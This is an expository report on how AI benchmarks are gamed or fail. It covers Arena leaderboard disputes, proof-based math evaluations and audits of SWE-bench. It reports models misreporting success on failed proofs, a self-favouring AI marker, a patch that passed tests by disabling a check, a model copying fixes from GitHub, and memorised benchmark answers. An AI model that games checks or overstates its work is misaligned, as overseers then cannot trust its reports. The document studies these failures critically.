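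The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but gives inconsistent results: about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is a reasonable estimate of the effect of luck.

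The simulation's larger gains come mostly from variants that differ in real strength. The Arena considers it useful for developers to find the version people like best. Users benefit from this if the developer then releases that version, but Meta released a different one.

Luck probably explains little of Maverick's fall. Cohere's two tests had roughly one other model for every four rating points. At that spacing, 22 extra points would raise a model five or six places, although models may be spaced differently near the top. A more likely explanation for most of the gap is that Meta tuned the experimental version for conversation.

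### What access to the votes is worth

Testing on the Arena also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model, but one whose model runs on someone else's service may have to request a 20% share. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, individual OpenAI and Google models appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small company.

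The Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of contests and that the paper had undercounted them. Adding the paper's 8.9% for fully open-source models to its 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, which is close to the Arena's figure. The Arena also wrote that any developer could request private tests and that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

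Past prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To estimate the value of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the final stage of training. They then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

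| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the training had fitted the model to the Arena without making it better in general. The MMLU result is weak evidence for this, because a model can become much better at conversation without learning new facts.

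The Arena's main objection was that no human had voted in this experiment. If voters had agreed with GPT-4o, the improvement would have been about 200 rating points. ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with the Arena's (98.6%), but that does not guarantee agreement about a model trained on Arena conversations. The experiment is good evidence that the data help with Arena-style prompts, but the gain in actual votes remains uncertain.

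Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a rating based mostly on questions in English. The Bradley-Terry calculation cannot correct for this, because it gives each model one strength for all questions.

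### How the Arena works in 2026

The Arena has since changed its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can publish a rating before a model's general release only if it confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The site also keeps a public list of retired models.

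Since September 2025, the Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. New votes reduce the effect of luck because they come after the developer has chosen its variant. If the site pools old and new votes, an excess of 13 points from 3,000 votes would shrink to about 1.4 points once the model had 27,000 votes in total.

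Developers can still test several anonymous variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every result and to set a limit, such as three variants at a time, but the current policy includes neither change.

The leading models now have very similar ratings. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. Kimi K3 was twelfth with 1489. By the rating formula, Claude Fable 5 would win only 52.6% of its contests with Kimi K3. The Arena now publishes each model's position with a range of possible ranks based on the margins of error.

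Since May 2026, Arena's rankings have also included votes from ordinary chats, which it converts into contests between two models. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. It corrects for both preferences as it does for style. A separate ranking for agents, launched in June, uses signs such as file downloads and repeated attempts as well as votes.

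Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. It has sold detailed performance analyses to AI developers and other businesses since September 2025, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Outsiders can check some of its work because it publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, but it shares results for unreleased variants only with their developers.

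## Competition mathematics: from final answers to written proofs and open problems

Once models had mastered school arithmetic, developers turned to contests for gifted pupils, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Every AIME answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on contests soon after they took place, to limit contamination. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from March 2025, scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants.

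Mathematicians, however, mostly write proofs, in which every step must follow from earlier ones. A correct answer with a faulty argument counts as a failure. Researchers therefore checked the contest scores by asking models for full proofs and having experts grade them.

### Full proofs for the USA Mathematical Olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a harder contest for which pupils qualify partly through the AIME. All six problems require proofs. The researchers began testing within hours of the problems' release and eventually had 11 models attempt each problem four times. The four markers had been on national olympiad teams or had reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven, with partial credit for real progress, for a maximum of 42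 points across the six problems.

Problem 5 shows how much a proof adds to an answer. It asks for every positive whole number *k* such that

(C(*n*, 0)^*k* + C(*n*, 1)^*k* + … + C(*n*, *n*)^*k*) / (*n* + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. When *n* is 2, the top line is 1 + 2^*k* + 1, which is divisible by 3 only if *k* is even. That rules out every odd number at once. Trying a few even values of *k* turns up no failures, so a solver can guess the correct answer, all even numbers, within minutes. An answer key would give that guess full marks. The hard part is proving that every even *k* works for every *n*, and no model averaged more than 0.3 of the seven points on this problem.

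The table gives average totals out of 42 for eight of the models, first from the experts and then from two language models that Petrov and colleagues tried out as markers.

| Model | Experts | o4-mini as marker | o3-mini as marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
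| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The best model earned 30% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model released before the contest to score above 5%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of the 168 solutions from those seven earned full marks.

The most common errors were leaps in logic, and few were arithmetic. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Models also checked a pattern for small numbers and then asserted it for all numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the markers could not find anywhere. People who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed to have succeeded. Two attempts by o3 were notable exceptions.

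Petrov and colleagues trace some of these errors to training. Developers commonly reward a model for putting the correct final answer in a marked box, and many of the models boxed an answer even when the problem did not ask for one. On problem 5, QwQ worked out that all even numbers meet the condition but then boxed only the number 2.

Scores fall from the AIME to the USAMO partly because the USAMO problems are harder to solve, so the drop overstates the difficulty of writing proofs. Marking the same problems by final answer and by proof would have separated the two effects. Still, the errors suggest that answer-only tests had missed a weakness, since a generalisation that happens to give the right answer gets the same credit on the AIME as a sound argument.

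Language models were poor substitutes for the experts as markers, even when given the marking scheme and a correct solution. The model o3-mini gave its own proofs more than 20 times as many points as the experts did, and it ranked QwQ first. Marks from o4-mini were closer to the experts', but they favoured models from OpenAI, its developer.

### The same model in a loop of checking and revising

Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were still far from capable of rigorous reasoning at olympiad level. The first results on the six new problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) looked similar. The MathArena team had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the most promising one for human marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the points.

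Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got a very different result from the same model on the same problems. They changed only the harness, which works in steps:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigour above reaching an answer.
2. It reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. With new instructions to act as a marker, the same model goes through the solution step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
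4. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from the list.
5. The model revises the solution, which then goes back to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a solution that passes the check five times and rejects one whose serious errors persist.

In this loop Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six problems. The paper gives this as 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 of 42 points; five out of six is 83.3%. In July the researchers had given the model hints on two of the five, suggesting induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2. When they later removed both hints, the model still solved the problems but needed more computing time.

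| Test of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Give final answers | 87.5% |
| USAMO | Write proofs, average of four attempts | 24.5% |
| IMO | Write 32 proofs and pick one | 31.6% |
| IMO | Write proofs in the loop | 5 of 6 problems |
| University contest (IMC) | Write proofs without the loop | 57.7% |
| University contest (IMC) | Write proofs in the loop | 94.5% |

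The last two results come from the MathArena team, who ran Huang and Yang's code on the International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC). Huang and Yang released the code before the contest took place, so they could not have adjusted the loop to its problems.

One reason for the improvement is that each step after the first draft gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 32,768 more tokens for reasoning, the limit for a single reply. Huang and Yang found that the model nearly always used all of its tokens on the first draft, and that this was too few for a typical IMO problem. Writing 32 separate solutions also takes a great deal of computing time, so more computing time cannot be the whole explanation. In the loop, the model could also repair a promising proof instead of starting again.

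Repeated checks matter because a single check is unreliable. If the model missed a certain flaw 30% of the time, and its checks were independent, the flaw would survive all five checks with a probability of 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. But the same model writes and checks the proof, so a flaw it never recognises would pass every time. The loop failed on Problem 6 with all three models that Huang and Yang tried, and Gemini's attempted proof relied on a false claim about how tiles could lie on a grid.

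The other two models, Grok-4 and GPT-5, had scored 21.4% and 38.1% in MathArena's test, but in the loop both solved the same five problems as Gemini. The harness therefore affected how the models compared as well as their scores.

### Gold-medal scores and the limits of a low score

Two companies announced gold-medal results on the same problems that month. An experimental OpenAI model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to a company statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five problems perfectly, and that IMO coordinators marked its work by the same criteria as students' work. A year earlier, the company's systems had scored 28 points with the help of specialised formal languages. Both 2025 models scored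 35 of 42 points and failed on problem 6, which only six of the 630 human contestants solved completely, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* treats Deep Think's success as realising potential that earlier models already had. Its author had written in March that o3-mini, whose proofs earned 0.9 points out of 42, seemed to have much of the raw material for many of the USAMO problems and might need only minor improvements. The gold medals are indirect evidence for this view, because different models won them. Huang and Yang's result is more direct evidence, because they left the model itself unchanged.

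A low score is thus weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Petrov and colleagues showed that 11 models wrote poor proofs when asked once, but their conclusion about what language models could do went beyond that evidence. A score from heavy elicitation can also be misread. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly to obtain correct solutions, so their result does not show how often a single run succeeds. A student who asks Gemini 2.5 Pro for a proof once should expect something closer to the plain scores, though the loop shows what a determined user could get from the model.

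### Problems that nobody has solved

Even a new contest problem has a known solution and may resemble older problems. Huang and Yang cite a finding that 8 of the 30 questions in the 2025 AIME closely resembled problems that were online before the contest. A model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems.

On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The solution shows that a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, when an outside force acts on it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced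 a stronger result, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

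With no answer key, somebody must check the argument itself. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify that each step follows from definitions and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is much stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Two kinds of error could remain. The theorem written in Lean might not be the Riemann hypothesis, so experts still had to read its statement. The checking program might also have a bug, so independent mathematicians ran several different checkers on the 17 million lines of code and found every step valid. A bug would have to affect all of these programs to let a false proof through. Two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof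 of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

One valid proof is enough to show that AI can help produce proofs of this difficulty, and neither a leaked answer nor a lenient marker can explain a valid proof.

### One success and no success rate

A solved problem does not show how often a system succeeds. Suppose one system can solve 1% of the open problems it tries and another can solve 50%. The first would solve about five problems if it tried 500, and the second would solve about five if it tried ten. Someone who heard only about the successes could not tell the systems apart. Failed attempts rarely make the news, although Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) mentions that by August Anthropic had published an earlier attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis.

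First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, comes closer to measuring a success rate. Mathematicians chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training data, and entrants had a week to get answers from their models. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Because the organisers fixed the list in advance, the results include failures as well as successes. But with only ten questions, a model that solved six would have a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for its success rate on similar questions.

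An open problem also makes it harder to separate the model's work from that of the people using it. By Alpöge's account, he started the search in an easier setting and steered it to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, while Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The Navier–Stokes announcement started a debate over how much people and machines had each contributed. Contest rules can settle this beforehand, as they did for OpenAI's model at the IMO. Researchers can also use an open problem only once. Later models may have read the published solution, so their results wouldn't be comparable.

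### Whether solving problems is the right measure

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration objecting to AI companies' use of major open problems as a benchmark. The medallists accept that language models can now solve such problems, but they regard solving problems as only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Tao (2026), who also signed the declaration, reproduces it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

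The medallists' argument is about validity. They write that when people solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, until students could learn it from a textbook. The solution was good evidence of understanding because people could hardly reach it without understanding. If a machine can, its solution may be much weaker evidence.

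The Riemann proof, which came ten weeks later, illustrates this concern. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have little idea why. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that this matters in practice because people who lack understanding cannot work out which questions they need answered, so a supply of correct answers is less useful than it sounds.

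Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign the letter, agrees that people learn a great deal from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered facts about sequences that helped him years later. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) disputes the ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding to solve problems, and he does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

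Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematics had already grown beyond what one person can understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages that no one can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce. He thinks it would be strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for being good at producing it.

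Nguyen's example shows that the link between proof and understanding was already weak in some cases, although in that case many people each understood a part. None of these replies shows that a solved problem is still good evidence of insight when a machine has done much of the work. The medallists' argument does not weaken the evidence that AI can prove hard theorems. Explaining them is a separate capability, which researchers could test by, for example, giving students a model's explanation of a proof and seeing whether they can then solve related problems.

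## Repairing software: auditing the tests and looking for remembered answers

A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, but most software has no comparable check. Programmers rely instead on tests, which run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, grades AI agents with such tests. In 2026 OpenAI audited a hand-picked version of SWE-bench and then its successor, and found that many of the tests rejected correct work and that models had memorized some of the answers.

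### From a bug report to a graded task

The 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user reports a fault in a post called an issue, and a developer proposes a change to the code. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they add it to the code, usually with new tests the developer wrote to confirm that it works.

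OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task starts from the code as it was before one accepted fix. The agent receives this old code and the text of the issue, but not the tests, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two kinds of test. Repair tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Regression tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if its patch passes all the tests.

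This design's weakness is that the developer wrote the repair tests to confirm one particular fix. In one task, scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, silently ignored a setting. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code gives a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent can't read.

In 2024 OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to help remove such tasks. Three of them independently rated each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or reported another major problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

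The result was SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4o solved 33.2% of tasks, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement was not only due to selecting easier tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half of all the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

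### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Either the remaining tasks were too hard for the models or the tests were rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

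In 49 of these tasks the tests were too narrow, because they required a detail of the developer's own solution. One task is to make a diagram tool in the code checker Pylint take account of type annotations, the labels that show what kind of data a variable holds. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent could make the diagrams correct with a function of any other name, and its patch would fail before the tests checked any diagrams.

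Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, checking for behaviour the task description did not specify. For example, one issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a function that misses a solution to certain equations. The developer's change fixed that fault and two others in the same function. The tests check all three fixes, but the task description covers only the first. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

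### Errors in both directions

If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks without having seen the fixes, a model with no memory of those fixes could score at most (500 − 82)/500, or 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score.

Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, a score of 80%, and 31 of those 400 are among the 82 flawed tasks. Without the 31 doubtful successes, the score would be 73.8%, so 80% overstates how many tasks the model solved by skill alone. But the model solved 369 of the 418 other tasks, or 88.3%, so 80% also understates how well it does when the tests are fair.

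Passing a nearly impossible task is evidence of contamination. Suppose a model that wasn't trained on the fix has a 5% chance of producing the required function name, and a model that memorized the fix has a 60% chance. A pass is then 12 times as likely from the model that memorized it. On a fair task, the chances might be 85% and 95%, so a pass would be almost no evidence of memorization.

The strength of this evidence depends on how close to impossible the tasks were. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that an agent may also guess an unstated detail or infer it from the surrounding code. If a model had a 5% chance on each of the 82 tasks, it would solve about four, and luck could not explain solving 31. But 30 leading agents solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu consider too strict. At that rate, a model would solve about 25 of the 82 tasks,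 and solving 31 would not be surprising. The 5% rate is probably more accurate for tasks that engineers called almost impossible, and remembered answers may have raised the 31% average too.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one Django task gives more direct evidence. The tests required an `edit_only` parameter, which wasn't requested in the issue. The model correctly recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. This information could have come from Django's public release notes, which a human developer might also have read, so the model may not have been trained on the benchmark itself.

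### Looking for remembered fixes

OpenAI also tested directly whether models remembered the tasks. It had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the fix and the tests for each task, and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could not have got from the conversation. A judge model rated how much task-specific information appeared. For the strongest cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

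All three models reproduced the fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one issue and produced the developer's fix, including the exact condition that the fix added to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file it came from. Gemini 3 Flash was given little more than a task's identifier and reproduced the fix, including its line numbers. OpenAI published these as examples and did not report how often each model did this, so they show that answers had leaked but not how many.

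Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how often four other models showed signs of remembering the tasks. They revealed each issue a piece at a time while human experts checked the model's output for details it had not yet been given. Every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks. Some of these signs, such as naming the right file, are weak evidence because a capable model might infer them. On more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled actual lines of the fix or details of the tests, which are harder to explain by inference.

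A model may remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway. To test whether familiarity raised the scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the fault without changing how the code behaved. In their example, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. The models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most.

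The models' familiarity with the code is a more likely explanation for the fall on SWE-bench Verified than the difficulty of working with disguised code. When the researchers disguised tasks created after the models' release, the agents needed more steps, but their success rate did not fall much. Some of this familiarity may be general knowledge of Django, which would help anyone who works with Django but not a company whose code is private.

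### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 larger tasks drawn from 41 projects; 731 of the tasks are public. The developers' fixes average 107 lines across four files. The researchers took the public tasks from projects whose licences restrict commercial reuse, to discourage AI companies from training on them. They also bought private code from startups for 276 of the other tasks.

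To make the tests fairer, people wrote out the requirements for each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests would call. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This overstates the improvement, because the starting figure matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium effort with a spending limit of $2 a task. Their paper also reports that, without that limit, GPT-5 at high effort scored 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6%. Models available at the start could therefore already achieve about 20 of the 57 points.

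In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews then went through the 286:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
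- Five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The engineers' choice of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so they are not independent estimates for the whole benchmark. Any fault that the filter missed in the other 445 tasks appears in neither count. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

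A score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 solved tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks in the benchmark were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little could account for about 69 of these. In the other 36 or more, the model passed tests that were too strict or didn't match the instructions. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix or looked it up. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those once they blocked the site.

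### How other audits compare

OpenAI sells models that are graded on these benchmarks, so it benefits when people blame the tests for its models' failures. Its February audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Overly strict tests are most common among such tasks, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362.

Other auditors had different interests and examined different tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had a language model judge agents' work on 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, covered every task in SWE-bench Verified and every public task in SWE-Bench Pro. They had two language models read each task's instructions and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix.

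| Audit | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | |
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | 40 of the 85 that five leading agents all failed | 14 invalid (35%) |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 flawed (59.4%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500 | 117 too strict (23%) |
| **SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks** | | |
| Datacurve, May 2026 | 30 chosen at random | Tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time |
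| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 that a filter had picked from 731 | 200 or 249 broken (27.4% or 34.1% of the 731) |
| Dan and colleagues, October 2026 | All 731 | 480 repaired or removed (66%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 731 | 258 too strict (35%) |

Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of all SWE-bench Verified tasks were invalid, far fewer than the 23% that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. Much of the difference may come from definitions, because Aggarwal and Hu flag a task if even one reasonable fix would fail its tests, although many agents may happen to choose the fix that the tests expect. On tasks that people had already classified, their method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, but most of these tasks were clear cases.

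The researchers also checked their flags by running code. They used a language model to loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the repair tests, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so for comparison they also loosened the tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% passed. Counting every newly accepted patch as correct would raise the leading agents' scores by up to 12 points. The true gain is probably smaller, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks.

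Errors in the other direction are also common. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches from three older agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also generated new tests to find patches that behaved differently from the developer's fix, and checked a sample by hand. Overall, they estimated that the agents' scores were about six points too high. One patch was meant to stop SymPy from wrongly reporting that coordinates were imaginary. It switched off the check in the situation where the false error occurred, so coordinates that really were imaginary also got through.

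Later work suggests that newer agents benefit from weak tests too. Aggarwal and Hu cite a 2026 study, *SWE-ABS*, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the 30 leading agents. A project's maintainers might still reject a patch that passes every test.

Writing new tasks does not reliably solve the problem. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are original, and people wrote its graders by hand to check how the code behaves rather than whether it matches a particular solution. Yet *TestJack* (2026), an audit of several coding benchmarks, found that the instructions for 29 of DeepSWE's tasks left out something important.

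Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 tasks that AI-assisted audits had flagged, and rejected the audits' complaints about 45 of them. The total of 480 repaired or removed tasks is higher than OpenAI's count partly because 228 of the repairs were to the grading software or the test environment. When engineers corrected a task's instructions, a colleague who had never seen the original task had to write a solution from the new text alone, and that solution had to pass the hidden tests.

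In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but agents that followed the original instructions reported "Sample.app". Once the instructions mentioned removing the ending, all five systems in the comparison solved the task. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. Many earlier failures were evidently caused by flaws in the benchmark. But the software fixes were public before these models came out, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot remove what a model memorized in training. The 99.4% may therefore overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar code.

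### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also have to publish

- how reviewers checked the tasks and what they removed,
- which unstated details the tests require,
- what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains,
- a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

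The separate score would show the gap between 80% and 88.3% in the example above. The case for publishing the reviews is also strong. OpenAI released its developers' ratings of individual tasks in 2024, and two years later Aggarwal and Hu used them to test their automated judges. But Ganhotra notes that OpenAI has not published its task-by-task findings from either 2026 audit. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate a model's score with the flawed tasks removed.

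Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for instance, it advertised a score of 73.1% on a private coding test without describing how it had chosen or checked the tasks. SWE-bench's makers would lose little by publishing a list of the details that its tests require, because the tests are already public. Full disclosure is harder for a private benchmark, because such a list could end up in training data. Its owner could instead let an outside auditor inspect the tasks and publish only the totals.

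## Useful code: maintainers' reviews and timed trials with developers

Better tests would show more reliably whether a patch fixes a fault, but maintainers also expect code to follow the project's conventions, be readable and come with documentation. A patch that works but needs an hour of tidying may save a developer little time. Researchers have therefore asked maintainers whether they would accept agents' patches, and timed developers working with and without AI.

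Much of this work comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

### Maintainers as graders

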